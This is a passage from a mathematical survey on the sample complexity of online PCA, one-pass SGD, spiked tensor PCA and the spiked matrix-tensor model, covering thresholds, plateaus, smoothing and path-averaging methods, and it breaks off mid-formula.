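In a single step, the noise is much larger than the average push. At λ = 1, s = 0.2 and d = 10,000, a random start with overlap 0.01 receives an average push of 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per sample, against noise of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁵. But the total push grows in proportion to the number of samples, while the accumulated noise grows only as the square root of that number. After d samples, the total push is about 0.0018 and the noise about 0.0028.

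### The threshold and the plateau

Without the noise and the cubic term, the overlap would grow like e^(αn/d)/√d and reach order one at n = d log d/(2α). Dey proves that this is also the threshold for the full recursion. Define

γ* = 1/(2α) = 1/(s(2λ² − s)),

and let n and d grow with n/(d log d) tending to a constant γ.

- If s > 2λ², the overlap tends to zero, whatever the number of samples.
- If s < 2λ² and γ < γ*, the overlap still tends to zero.
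- If s < 2λ² and γ > γ*, the absolute value of the overlap tends to √(α/β) = √((λ² − s/2)/(λ²(1 + s/2))).

At the last value, the linear growth and the cubic damping cancel. This plateau is below 1 for every positive s, because each new sample adds as much noise as the first. Running the algorithm longer at the same step size does not raise the plateau.

For λ = 1 and d = 10,000, d log d is 92,103. With s = 0.2, the threshold is about 256,000 samples and the plateau is 0.90. Raising s to 1 lowers the threshold to about 92,000 samples, but also lowers the plateau to 0.58. Ordinary PCA achieves weak recovery once n exceeds d/λ⁴, which is 10,000 samples here.

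Comparing the thresholds alone overstates the advantage of PCA, because PCA is still inaccurate just above its threshold. If we set the known limiting overlap of PCA equal to the plateau, most terms cancel and leave n = 2d/(sλ²). PCA matches the two plateaus with 100,000 and 20,000 samples, while Oja's algorithm needs 2.6 and 4.6 times as many just to reach its threshold. For small s, this ratio approaches (log d)/4, so at equal accuracy the random start multiplies the number of samples needed by a factor that grows slowly with the dimension.

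Dey simulated the algorithm at six dimensions from 500 to 10,000, two values of λ (1 and 2) and four step sizes, with 100 runs for each combination. Every run continued to three times the predicted threshold. The median overlap rose in a window around the threshold, more sharply as d grew, and levelled off at the predicted plateau. The table lists the predictions at d = 10,000, with the limiting overlap of PCA on the same number of samples for comparison.

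| λ | s | Threshold in samples | Plateau | PCA with as many samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 484,755 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 255,843 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 109,647 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 92,103 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 116,587 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 59,041 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 20,744 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 13,158 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The step that minimizes the threshold is s = λ², which gives γ* = 1/λ⁴. PCA's threshold has the same constant, multiplied by d instead of d log d. Dey calls the match curious but doesn't explain it. With this step, the plateau is 1/√(2 + λ²), which decreases as the signal gets stronger. At λ = 2, Oja's algorithm would pass its threshold after about 5,800 samples but settle at an overlap of 0.41.

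### What a warm start would save

The plateau and the limit on the step size were known before. Wang and Lu (2016), in *Online Learning for Sparse PCA in High Dimensions*, studied a version of Oja's algorithm for signals with many zero coordinates, and treated the original algorithm as a special case. They assumed an initial overlap m₀ that stays away from zero as d grows. The overlap then follows a deterministic curve in t = n/d,

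m(t)² = α/(β + (α/m₀² − β)e^(−2αt)),

with the same α and β as in Dey's recursion. This curve comes close to the plateau after a number of samples proportional to d. If m₀ = 0, the overlap stays at zero, as in the other fixed-time limits.

In their simulations at d = 10,000, Wang and Lu drew the starting coordinates from a distribution with positive mean. The signal's coordinates were nonnegative, so the initial overlap was about 0.16. At λ = 1 and s = 0.2, such a start would need roughly 150,000 fewer samples than the 256,000 that a random start needs.

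Together, the two results also suggest a way to choose the step size. Dey keeps s constant, which forces a compromise between a quick escape and an accurate estimate. Suppose instead that we run the algorithm with s = 1 up to its threshold and then switch to s = 0.2. At λ = 1 and d = 10,000, a typical run has an overlap of about 0.52 when we switch and, according to Wang and Lu's curve, reaches 0.89 after a further 115,000 samples. The total is about 207,000 samples, compared with about 361,000 with s = 0.2 throughout.

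### Chance at the threshold

Near the threshold, the outcome varies from run to run even in the limit of infinite dimension. Dey proves that at n = γ* d log d + ηd, where η is any fixed number, the absolute overlap converges in distribution to

ρe^(αη)|G| / √(ρ⁴ + e^(2αη)G²),

where ρ is the plateau and G is a standard Gaussian variable. As η goes from very negative to very positive values, this expression rises from 0 to ρ.

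The proof follows the overlap in two stages. The first ends slightly more than order d samples before the threshold, when the overlap is still small but already much larger than 1/√d. Up to that point the cubic term is negligible, so the recursion is linear and the overlap equals e^(αn/d) times

m₀ + (1/d) Σ e^(−αk/d) × (noise of sample k).

The first term has variance 1/d. The second is a sum of many small independent contributions, so it is also approximately Gaussian, with variance s²(1 + λ²)/(2αd). Early samples contribute most, because the growth has more time to amplify their noise. The two variances add up to 1/(ρ²d). In the second stage, the overlap is large enough that fresh noise has no effect in the limit, and the overlap follows Wang and Lu's curve to the plateau. G is therefore determined while the estimate is still close to the equator.

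At λ = 1, s = 0.2 and exactly the threshold sample size, the formula predicts that the middle half of runs fall between 0.33 and 0.74. With s = 1, that range is 0.40 to 0.55, already close to the plateau of 0.58. Dey compared the signed overlaps of the 100 runs at d = 10,000 with the predicted distribution for every pair of λ and s, and found very good agreement.

This randomness spreads the transition over a window of order d samples around a threshold of order d log d, so the window's width relative to the threshold shrinks only as 1/log d. At practical dimensions, an unlucky run can therefore be very late. About 8% of runs have |G| below 0.1, and with λ = 1, s = 0.2 and d = 10,000, these runs lag at least 128,000 samples (half the threshold) behind a run with |G| = 1.

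The same decomposition shows why the final overlap can have the opposite sign to the initial one. The final sign is the sign of G, which combines the start with the accumulated noise. At s = 1 and λ = 1, the noise contributes twice as much variance as the start. In general, the correlation between G and the initial overlap equals the plateau ρ, and two Gaussian variables with this correlation have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. That is about 86% for s = 0.2 and 70% for s = 1. As in the spiked matrix problem, a change of sign is harmless. The noise also moves the estimate off the equator when the initial overlap is exactly zero.

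Ben Arous and colleagues used a slightly different update, which removes the component of the gradient along θ before taking the step. Dey proves that this version has the same threshold, plateau and random limit.

### One-pass SGD close to the equator

Online PCA follows a more general pattern, in which noise dominates near a fixed point and the motion elsewhere is almost deterministic. *Online ICA* (Li, Wang and Liu, 2016) described this pattern for independent component analysis, the problem of separating a mixture into independent sources. SGD starts at an unstable equilibrium, drifts away as a mean-repelling Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, follows a differential equation to a minimum and then fluctuates around it. The paper's limits take the step size to zero with the dimension d fixed, so they do not show how the number of samples needed for the first phase grows with d.

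Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, let the dimension grow together with the number of steps. They track a fixed number of summary statistics, such as the overlap and the length of the estimate. Their main condition is that the average change and the variance of these statistics depend, in the limit, only on the statistics themselves. The path of the statistics then converges to the solution of a stochastic differential equation whose drift consists of gradient flow on the population loss and a correction from the squared noise in the gradients.

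In the estimation problems here, the critical step size is of order 1/d. For much smaller steps, the correction vanishes and the summary statistics follow gradient flow on the population loss. At the critical size, the correction remains and can create new fixed points or change the stability of old ones. Because Oja's algorithm includes a rescaling, the theorem does not cover it, but its drift also splits into a term from gradient flow on the population loss, sλ²(m − m³), and a correction, −(s²/2)(m + λ²m³).

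In all the examples that Ben Arous and colleagues study, the random term also vanishes in the limit as long as the statistics change by amounts of order one. This leaves an ordinary differential equation, in which the overlap again stays at zero from a random start. To see any motion, one has to rescale the overlap to m̃ = √d m. The drift and the noise then have the same order of magnitude, and the limit is a diffusion.

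Their simplest example is a stream of noisy matrices λθ*θ*ᵀ + W, with fresh independent standard Gaussian entries in W at every step. SGD minimizes the squared distance between each matrix and θθᵀ, and the length of θ is free, so m here stands for θ·θ* rather than the cosine. With step size 1/d, the part of θ perpendicular to the signal settles at length one, and the magnified overlap then obeys

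dm̃ = 4(λ − 1)m̃ dt + 2√2 dB.

This Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process pulls the overlap back to zero when λ < 1 and pushes it away when λ > 1. Ben Arous and colleagues call this change at λ = 1 a dynamical analogue of the BBP transition, and their simulations at dimensions 1,500 and 2,000 show both behaviours. The critical value depends on the step size. With step s/d, the same equations give repulsion whenever λ > s, so a smaller step lets the algorithm detect a weaker spike.

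Such a diffusion describes the overlap only while the overlap is of order 1/√d. Ben Arous and colleagues expected that joining such processes over a sequence of increasing scales would prove recovery in order d log d steps, but they did not do this. Dey's two-stage proof makes the connection for the spiked covariance.

### When the sign of the drift changes

*Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (Rangriz, 2025) applies the theorem to single-index models with squared loss, step size s/d and an estimate whose length is free to vary. Once the length has settled, the magnified overlap again follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. For information exponent 2, the drift can have either sign.

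Both possibilities occur in phase retrieval, depending on u, the squared length of an estimate on the equator. The drift of the magnified overlap is −12(u − 1)m̃, so the equator repels the estimate when u < 1 and attracts it when u > 1. For very small steps, u settles at 1/3, because an estimate with no information about the direction fits the responses best when it is short. Gradient noise makes the estimate longer, and larger steps add more noise. If the responses have no noise, the length diverges when s is above about 0.09. For smaller s, u has a stable value, which is always less than one, so the equator repels the estimate.

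For example, s = 0.05 gives u ≈ 0.44. If the overlap keeps growing at the corresponding rate, as it does in online PCA, a random start at d = 10,000 needs about 138,000 samples to escape. Rangriz does not prove such a sample size, because the limit theorem covers only on the order of d steps.

Noise in the responses can reverse the drift, but only when its variance exceeds 4, twice the variance of the noiseless response z². Even then, s must lie in a narrow range just below the value at which the length diverges. For a noise variance of 10, the range is about 0.0455 to 0.0475. With a smaller step, the equator repels again.

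The distribution of the data can also change the drift. In *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent*, Gheissari and Jagannath (2025) replace the Gaussian coordinates of x with independent coordinates that have the same mean and variance. If the start and the signal are spread over many coordinates, the deterministic limits stay the same, but the diffusion near the equator may change. Their counterexample uses a link that combines the second and third Hermite polynomials, a signal with equal coordinates, and data with a nonzero third moment. By the central limit theorem, the projections x·θ and x·θ* are still almost Gaussian, but the remaining error adds a drift of order 1/√d. This drift is negligible when the overlap is of order one, but at a random start it is as large as the overlap. The exact constants for escape may therefore be wrong for data that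 match the Gaussian case only in mean and variance.

Rangriz proves that, for Gaussian data and information exponents of 3 and above, the drift always points back to the equator when the length starts at its stable value. At an overlap of order 1/√d, the slope of the population loss towards the signal is proportional to m^(k−1), which is too small to appear in the limit. The noise in each gradient lengthens the estimate, and the length stays stable only if the loss shrinks the estimate at the same rate, which also shrinks the overlap. A random start therefore stays at an overlap of order 1/√d over any fixed multiple of d samples, for every step constant s and noise level at which the length has a stable value.

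## Spiked tensors and flatter critical points: where random starts need far more data

When the information exponent k is 3 or more, a random start multiplies the number of samples that one-pass SGD needs by a power of the dimension, compared with only a logarithmic factor in online PCA.

### The spiked tensor model

A tensor of order k is an array of numbers with k indices, so a matrix is a tensor of order 2. In the spiked tensor model, the observer receives n noisy copies of the tensor θ*^(⊗k), whose entries are all the products of k coordinates of θ*. Every entry of every copy carries independent standard Gaussian noise. The average of the copies is

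T = θ*^(⊗k) + Z/√n,

where the entries of Z are again standard Gaussian. Tensor PCA is the problem of estimating θ* from T. For k = 2 it is essentially the spiked matrix problem with λ = √(n/d), and much of the literature uses this λ in place of n for larger k too.

The usual loss is −⟨T, θ^(⊗k)⟩, where the inner product multiplies each entry of T by the matching product of coordinates of θ and sums the results. The average loss is −m^k, so the information exponent equals the order of the tensor. A single-index model whose link is the Hermite polynomial h_k has the same population loss up to a constant.

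At k = 4 and d = 1,000, the tensor has a trillion entries, and the signal in a typical entry is about 10⁻⁶. After averaging a million copies, the noise in each entry is still a thousand times larger than the signal. In principle, n of order d is enough to find θ*, but no known fast algorithm succeeds with close to that few copies.

### What one-pass SGD needs

For starts on the signal's side of the equator, Ben Arous and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds that differ only by logarithmic factors. With a suitable step size, one-pass SGD achieves strong recovery if n grows faster than

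- d for k = 1,
- d(log d)² for k = 2,
- d^(k−1)(log d)² for k ≥ 3.

It fails to achieve even weak recovery if n grows more slowly than d for k = 1, d log d for k = 2, or d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3. In the last case, the lower bound assumes that the step constant s is at most of order √(d/n). For larger bounded steps, the theorems show failure only up to about d^(k/2) samples. They also assume that the population loss keeps falling from the equator to the signal and that the gradient noise has bounded moments, though the noise need not be Gaussian.

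A short calculation explains the power d^(k−1). Suppose that at overlap m, one sample's gradient has an average component S towards the signal and noise of size N in each of the d directions. A step with constant s raises the overlap by sS/d on average. As in online PCA, the rescaling then shrinks it, here by about s²N²m/(2d). The push wins only if s is below 2S/(N²m). At half this limit, the number of samples needed to double the overlap is of order

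d m² (N/S)².

For the spiked tensor, N is of order one and S is of order m^(k−1), so the number of samples needed to double m is d/m^(2(k−2)). At m = 1/√d, this equals d^(k−1). Each later doubling takes a quarter as many samples as the one before for k = 3, and a sixteenth as many for k = 4. Ben Arous and colleagues get the same rate from a slightly different condition. They require the noise in the signal's direction, which adds up to about s√n/d over n samples, to stay no larger than the initial overlap.

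For k = 4 and d = 1,000, the calculation gives a step constant of about 1/1,000 and a billion samples. Each sample then pushes the overlap by about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ and adds noise of about 10⁻⁶. After a billion samples, the pushes and the noise each add up to about 0.03, about the size of the initial overlap.

Once the overlap is of order one, the same formula gives order d samples for every k. The exponent therefore determines how many samples the search phase needs but has little effect on the descent phase. In the example, the descent needs a few thousand samples if the user raises the step size after the search. If the step constant stays at 1/1,000, the descent needs on the order of a million samples, which is a thousandth of the total.

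Ben Arous and colleagues also ran one-pass SGD with the link z³ − 3z at d = 3,000. They gave the random starts 90 million samples (10d²) and the starts from an overlap of 0.5 only 1.5 million. The contrast was the same as in their phase retrieval runs.

### The same barrier with all the data in hand

*Algorithmic thresholds for tensor PCA* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2018) studies gradient flow and Langevin dynamics, which use the whole tensor T at every moment. From a uniformly random starting point on the signal's side, both methods reach any overlap below 1 in a time that does not grow with d, provided that n exceeds d^(k−1) by some power of d, however small. One-pass SGD has the same rate even though it uses each sample for only a single step, so discarding samples may not be why it needs so much data.

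In their time units, the overlap under Langevin dynamics near the equator follows approximately

dm/dt = βkλm^(k−1) − m + (push from the noise in T),

where β is the inverse temperature and λ = √(n/d). The term −m is again the pull of the injected noise. The noise in T contributes a push of random sign, of order 1/√d at a random start. With m = 1/√d, the first term dominates only if λ is larger than about d^((k−2)/2), which means that n must be larger than d^(k−1). Gradient flow has no injected noise, but the noise in T still creates the same barrier. For k = 2 the first two terms are both proportional to m, so a constant λ suffices.

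Below this level, Ben Arous and colleagues proved failure only for starts drawn from the equilibrium distribution that Langevin dynamics would have if T contained noise alone, restricted to the signal's side of the equator. From such a start, the dynamics take time exponential in some power of d to leave the equator. The sphere has so much more area near the equator than farther out that the small improvement in the loss from moving toward the signal cannot compensate.

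Langevin dynamics is conjectured to fail from a uniformly random start, and Das and Schramm (2026) describe this as still open in *Averaged Annealed Markov Chains Achieve the Algorithmic Threshold for Tensor PCA*. It does not fail from every point on the equator. Ben Arous and colleagues show that once λ exceeds a constant, it achieves weak recovery from some points with overlap of order 1/√d, because the noise in T happens to push towards the signal there.

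AMP and power iteration from random starts also need about d^(k−1) samples. Several other polynomial-time methods need only d^(k/2), which for k = 4 and d = 1,000 means a million samples instead of a billion. The simplest is the partial trace. For k = 3 it is the vector

v_i = Σ_j T_ijj.

The squares of the signal's coordinates add up to one, so the signal part of v is exactly θ*. The noise in each coordinate has variance d/n, so the noise vector has length about d/√n. The overlap of v with the signal is therefore about 1/√(1 + d²/n). With n = d² samples, the overlap is about 0.71. With only d^(3/2) samples, it is about d^(−1/4), which is small but much larger than the overlap of a random start.

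For k = 4, summing over one pair of indices gives a spiked matrix, θ*θ*ᵀ plus noise of variance d/n in each entry. Its top eigenvector correlates with the signal once n exceeds a constant times d². Das and Schramm report a widespread belief that no polynomial-time algorithm for tensor PCA succeeds with far fewer than d^(k/2) samples. Lower bounds for several broad classes of algorithms support this belief.

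### Smoothing the loss

The partial trace works because it combines information from the whole sphere. Das and Schramm explain this using the gradient of the loss at random points. The correlation between the noise in the loss at two unit vectors is the k-th power of their inner product. For two random vectors this is of order d^(−k/2), so the noise is nearly independent between them. For odd k, the signal's contribution to the gradient points towards θ* on both sides of the equator. Averaging the gradient over the sphere therefore removes much of the noise and keeps the signal, which improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of order d^((k−1)/4). For k = 3 the average gradient is proportional to the partial trace, because the average of θ_jθ_l over the sphere is 1/d if j = l and 0 otherwise.

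Damian and colleagues build a milder form of this averaging into one-pass SGD. They replace the loss at θ by its average over the points

(θ + ρz)/√(1 + ρ²),

where z is a random unit vector perpendicular to θ and ρ sets the radius. For k = 3, the overlap of such a point is (m + ρζ)/√(1 + ρ²), where ζ = z·θ* has mean zero and variance close to 1/d. Averaging the cube turns the population loss −m³ into

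−(m³ + 3ρ²m/d)/(1 + ρ²)^(3/2).

The new term is linear in m, so the smoothed loss slopes towards the signal even on the equator. For k = 4, the new term is 6ρ²m²/d. Smoothing lowers the exponent to 1 for odd k and to 2 for even k, but the coefficient of the new term shrinks as d grows.

Smoothing helps because it reduces the noise more than the push toward the signal. For k = 3, d = 10,000 and ρ = d^(1/4) = 10, the push at a random start becomes about 10 times weaker, but the noise in each direction becomes about 1,000 times weaker. The ratio N/S falls from about d to about √d, and the formula for one-pass SGD then gives d^(3/2) samples to reach an overlap of m = d^(−1/4), which is 0.1 here. From that point, SGD can use the original loss, which needs about d/m² samples, also d^(3/2). The total is of order a million samples, compared with 100 million without smoothing. A larger radius does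 not help further, because all the points share the noise in the partial trace, so it does not average out.

For single-index models, Damian and colleagues prove that SGD on a smoothed loss needs about d^(k/2) samples for k ≥ 2. They give a matching lower bound for correlational methods, which use the responses only through averages of y times some function of x. For tensors, Biroli, Cammarota and Ricci-Tersenghi had earlier proposed following an averaged gradient. Das and Schramm describe the evidence for this proposal as heuristic calculations and simulations for k = 3.

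### Transforming the responses or using each sample twice

In a single-index model, a method can succeed with fewer than d^(k/2) samples if it uses the responses nonlinearly. For example, if we replace every response y by T(y) for some function T before running SGD, the data follow a single-index model with link T(σ(z)), which may have a smaller information exponent.

Take σ(z) = z³ − 3z, with exponent 3, and cube the responses. The coefficient of the new link on h₁ is the average of z(z³ − 3z)³. Expanding the product and inserting the moments of a standard Gaussian gives

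945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324.

The coefficient is nonzero, so the exponent drops from 3 to 1. In practice a bounded T is safer, because cubed responses can be extremely large. An indicator of y > 2 also works, since z³ − 3z exceeds 2 only when z exceeds 2, so any response above 2 means that z is positive. With the transformed responses, one-pass SGD with a suitable loss needs order d samples, compared with about d² for the original responses.

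The generative exponent, the lowest value such transformations can reach, is therefore 1 for this link. Wei and colleagues place the idea in a line of work that includes three papers from 2024. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues introduced the name, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues studied reusing batches, and Lee, Oko and colleagues studied polynomial links.

Reusing a batch can produce such a transformation without anyone choosing T. Consider two consecutive steps on the same sample with the correlation loss, and let a = x·θ. The first step adds (s/d)yσ′(a)x to θ. This barely moves θ, but because ‖x‖² is close to d, it changes x·θ from a to about a + s y σ′(a). The second step is then proportional to

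y σ′(a + s y σ′(a)) x,

which is no longer linear in y. For σ = h₃, σ′ is quadratic, and the expression contains a term in y³. At zero overlap, this term contributes an average push of 81s² towards the signal, where a fresh sample contributes none. SGD that sees each sample twice therefore behaves near the equator as if the exponent were 1.

These methods cannot lower the exponent of phase retrieval below 2. For any even link σ, including this one, T(σ(z)) is even for every T, so the coefficient on h₁ stays zero. Any reduction in the data phase retrieval needs has to come from another change, such as using the full batch at every step.

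Transforming the response does help for some even links with a higher exponent. For h₄, very large responses occur only when |z| is large, so an indicator of large y has a nonzero coefficient on h₂, and the exponent falls from 4 to 2. No transformation helps for z² exp(−z²), however. Each response below the maximum can come from two values of z², one below 1 and one above. The probabilities of these values are inversely proportional to their distances from 1, so the average of z² given the response is 1. The coefficient on h₂ is therefore zero for every T, and the generative exponent stays at 4.

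Tensor PCA has no scalar responses to transform, so there d^(k/2) remains the benchmark.

### Averaging a path that stays on the equator

Smoothing changes the loss, and transforming the responses changes the data. Wei and colleagues leave both as they are and run Langevin dynamics on the ordinary empirical loss, at a temperature so high that the path never leaves the equator. They then estimate the signal from the average of the path. Their equation on the unit sphere is

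dθ = (−½(d − 1)θ + εb(θ)) dt + (random motion along the sphere),

where b(θ) is the negative gradient of the empirical loss and ε is a very small inverse temperature.

With ε = 0, this is Brownian motion on the sphere, which spends equal time in regions of equal area and has a long-run average of zero. The analysis runs the actual dynamics alongside a Brownian motion driven by the same noise and follows the difference between the two. The gradient pushes this difference by εb(θ) per unit time, while the first term pulls it back at rate (d − 1)/2. The difference therefore stays small at all times, and its average over a long run approaches

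(2ε/(d − 1)) b̄,

where b̄ is the average of b over the whole sphere. For odd k, this is the direction of the partial trace. The path thus carries out the averaging that smoothing performs explicitly.

For even k, b̄ vanishes because the gradients at θ and −θ cancel, so Wei and colleagues average the matrix θθᵀ instead. Its long-run average is I/d plus a small matrix containing a spike θ*θ*ᵀ, and they take the top eigenvector of this average. They prove recovery to any fixed accuracy with order d^(k/2) samples for even k and d^((k+1)/2) for odd k, in both tensor PCA and single-index models.

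This requires a very long run. For a spiked tensor with k = 3, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the path's bias towards the signal is about 6ε/d² = 6 × 10⁻⁷, while its overlap with the signal at a typical moment is about 0.03 in either direction. The average of N independent random unit vectors has length about 1/√N, so the random part of the average shrinks to the size of the bias only after about three trillion independent positions.

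For odd k, Wei and colleagues need a run time of order d^k/ε². For even k, their theorem gives d^(k+1)/ε², but the proof in their appendix uses d^(k+2)/ε². Since ε must be smaller than d^(−(k−3)/2) for odd k and d^(−(k−2)/2) for even k, the run time is at least of order d^(2k−3) for odd k and, using the appendix's rate, d^(2k) for even k. The long run requires no new data because the dynamics use the same n samples throughout.

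Wei and colleagues also ran simulations at d = 100, replacing Langevin dynamics with SGD that draws one sample at random from a fixed dataset at each step and adds no extra noise. They used 100,000 samples for the links h₃ and h₄, and 10 million for h₅. For h₃ and h₅, the average of the iterates converged to the signal's direction, while the iterates stayed near the equator. For h₄, the average contained no information, but the top eigenvector of the average of θθᵀ recovered the signal. Wei and colleagues conjecture that such SGD has guarantees like those for Langevin dynamics. This is hard to prove because the noise of SGD depends on the data, so without a signal its path would not cover the sphere evenly.

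Estimating the signal therefore does not require escaping the equator. The conjectured barrier for Langevin dynamics applies to the path's position at a given time. Even if the path is almost uncorrelated with the signal at every moment, it can still have a small, persistent bias from which the signal can be estimated.

### Removing the rounding for odd k

For k = 3, rounding k/2 up to 2 gives d² samples, which is no better than one-pass SGD. Wei and colleagues remove the rounding by adding a second stage. With d^(k/2) samples, the average of the path has an overlap m of about d^(−1/4). One-pass SGD can continue from there with d^(k/2) fresh samples, by the formula d/m^(2(k−2)). The table shows the resulting numbers at d = 1,000, without constants or logarithms.

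| k | One-pass SGD | Average of the path alone | With a second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 million | 1 million | 32,000 |
| 4 | 1 billion | 1 million | 1 million |
| 5 | 1 trillion | 1 billion | 32 million |

Das and Schramm show that for tensor PCA the second stage needs no fresh data. They run Langevin dynamics at high temperature, average the path, and restart the dynamics from this average at a constant temperature on the same tensor. For every k ≥ 3, this gives strong recovery once n exceeds a constant times d^(k/2), where even k uses the matrix version of the average. The restart succeeds because it begins at an overlap of d^(−1/4), where the signal's push can match the pull towards the equator when λ is of order d^((k−2)/4), which corresponds to n of order d^(k/2).

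For odd k, the difficulty is that the new starting point depends on the noise in T, so it might lie near one of the many local optima that the noise creates. Das and Schramm observe that the average of the path depends essentially only on the linear part of the noise, the part that appears in the partial trace, and that the rest of the noise is independent of this part. They then compare the dynamics with a run on a tensor without a signal. Such a run contains no information about θ*, so the noise pushes it in the direction of θ* only by order 1/√d. A change-of-measure argument transfers this bound to the real dynamics. The transfer becomes less accurate as the signal's influence grows, but it is needed only until the overlap reaches about λ^(−1/(k−1)), after which the signal outweighs even the worst possible noise. For k = 3 and n of order d^(3/2), this means following the overlap from about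 d^(−1/4) to d^(−1/8).

The proven bound on computing time is still far from practical. For signals with coordinates ±1/√d, Das and Schramm prove that the same sample size suffices for Glauber dynamics, which updates one coordinate at a time. For odd k, their bound is about d^(3k) operations, compared with d^k for spectral methods. At k = 3 and d = 1,000, that is about 10²⁷ operations compared with 10⁹. They believe the gap comes from their analysis, which requires an extremely high temperature in the first stage.

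They also believe that the averaging is necessary when n is far below d^(k−1), and that gradually lowering the temperature from a random start would not be enough. A proof would settle the conjecture that local dynamics at a fixed temperature stay trapped near the equator.

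## A matrix and a tensor observed together: gradient flow that passes bad minima

In the spiked matrix problem, ±e₁ are the only local minima, so gradient flow meets no bad minima, meaning local minima that carry little or no information about the signal. A noisy tensor does create them. In *Marvels and Pitfalls of the Langevin Algorithm in Noisy High-dimensional Inference*, Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2018) combined matrix and tensor observations in one model to find out when bad minima stop a gradient method.

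### The spiked matrix-tensor model

The observer receives a symmetric matrix and a symmetric tensor of order p ≥ 3, both built from the same unit vector θ*:

Y_ij = √d θ*_i θ*_j + noise of variance Δ₂,

T_{i₁…i_p} = √(d(p−1)!) θ*_{i₁} ⋯ θ*_{i_p} + noise of variance Δ_p.

Dividing Y by √(dΔ₂) gives the spiked matrix of the earlier sections with λ² = 1/Δ₂, so the BBP transition for the matrix alone is at 1/Δ₂ = 1. The tensor alone is of little use to any known fast algorithm. For p = 3 and Δ_p = 4, it is equivalent to about d/12 of the noisy copies in the previous section. At d = 10,000 that is about 830 copies, while fast methods need on the order of a million.

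The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the two observations. Divided by d and without constants, its average is

L(m) = −m²/(2Δ₂) − m^p/(pΔ_p).

The information exponent is 2. Near the equator, the matrix term contributes a slope proportional to the overlap m, which makes zero overlap unstable, while the tensor's slope is proportional to m^(p−1) and negligible. But the tensor's noise is equally strong everywhere on the sphere and creates many minima in the landscape.

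*High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics* (Bonnaire, Ghio and colleagues, 2023) explains that with a tensor alone, the bad minima on the equator remain at any fixed signal strength, because the signal term has neither slope nor curvature there. The matrix adds curvature. All the thresholds then lie at values of Δ₂ and Δ_p that do not depend on d, and the equations for the dynamics are simple enough to solve. Gradient flow can also be compared with AMP designed for the posterior distribution, which achieves weak recovery whenever 1/Δ₂ > 1, for every Δ_p. The conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm outperforms AMP extends to this model.

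### Counting minima

The Kac–Rice formula counts the critical points of a random function. In one dimension, the number of zeros of a function f is

∫ δ(f(x)) |f′(x)| dx,

because the delta function contributes 1/|f′| at each zero and the second factor cancels this. In d dimensions, the gradient takes the place of f and the determinant of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, takes the place of f′. To count only minima, we keep the points where all the eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive.

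At any fixed point on the sphere, the gradient and Hessian of this loss are Gaussian, so the average number of minima can be computed as an integral over the sphere. The integrand is the probability density of the gradient at zero times the average determinant of the Hessian. Every factor is exponential in d, so the average number of minima at overlap m has the form e^(dΣ(m)), where Σ is called the complexity. Sarao Mannelli, Krzakala and colleagues (2019) proved a formula for Σ in this model in *Passed & Spurious*.

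If Σ(m) is negative, the average number of minima at that overlap tends to zero, so a typical landscape has none there. If it is positive, the average is exponentially large, but rare landscapes with very many minima could account for it. A second paper, *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?* (Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues, 2019), therefore also estimates the count in a typical landscape, using the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from physics. On the equator, the average and typical counts agree.

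As 1/Δ₂ increases, informative minima first separate from the band of bad minima around the equator. At still larger 1/Δ₂, the complexity of the whole band becomes negative. The landscape is then "trivial", meaning that every remaining minimum is, to leading order, as correlated with the signal as the best ones.

The exponential growth with d can be very slow. For p = 3, Δ_p = 4 and 1/Δ₂ = 1.37, the formula gives a complexity of only about 0.00012 at zero overlap. The exponential factor is e¹²⁴ at d = 1,000,000 but about 3.5 at d = 10,000, where the factors that the formula omits matter just as much.

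### Where gradient flow succeeds

*Passed & Spurious* compares this count with gradient flow. In the limit of large d, three functions describe the flow: the overlap m(t), the correlation C(t,s) between the estimates at times t and s, and the response R(t,s), which measures how much a small push at time s moves the estimate at time t. They satisfy a closed set of DMFT equations. Zero overlap is a fixed point of these equations, so Sarao Mannelli and colleagues solved them numerically starting from m = 10⁻¹⁰.

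The time at which the overlap reached half its final value grew as 1/Δ₂ decreased. For p = 3 and Δ_p = 4, a power law fitted to this time diverged at 1/Δ₂ = 1.35. The bad minima disappear only above 1.57, so between these values gradient flow finds the signal despite the bad minima. The flow is already slow just above 1.57, even though no bad minima remain there.

The table lists the values of 1/Δ₂ above which each method works, or above which the landscape is trivial, for p = 3.

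| | Δ_p = 4 | Δ_p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AMP for the posterior | 1 | 1 |
| AMP for the same loss as gradient flow | 1.21 | 1.62 |
| Gradient flow, extrapolated from numerical solutions | 1.35 | 1.97 |
| Gradient flow, from the formula below | 1.37 | 2 |
| No bad minima | 1.57 | 2.57 |

Where gradient flow and the second version of AMP succeed, they reach the same error as the most informative minima in the Kac–Rice count.

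When the tensor is more accurate, gradient flow needs a more accurate matrix to succeed. Reducing Δ_p from 4 to 1 raises the threshold on 1/Δ₂ from 1.37 to 2, because the loss gives more weight to accurate observations, which also amplifies the roughness they add. Without the tensor, gradient flow would succeed for every 1/Δ₂ > 1. At 1/Δ₂ = 1.2 and Δ_p = 4, gradient flow on both observations fails, while the top eigenvector of the matrix alone has an overlap of about 0.41 with the signal.

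### From marginal minima to the signal

*Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?* explains the threshold through the Hessian. Define

A = 1/Δ₂ + (p−1)/Δ_p and κ = (1/Δ₂)/√A.

At a critical point on the equator, the Hessian along the sphere is

√A (G + hI − κ θ*θ*ᵀ),

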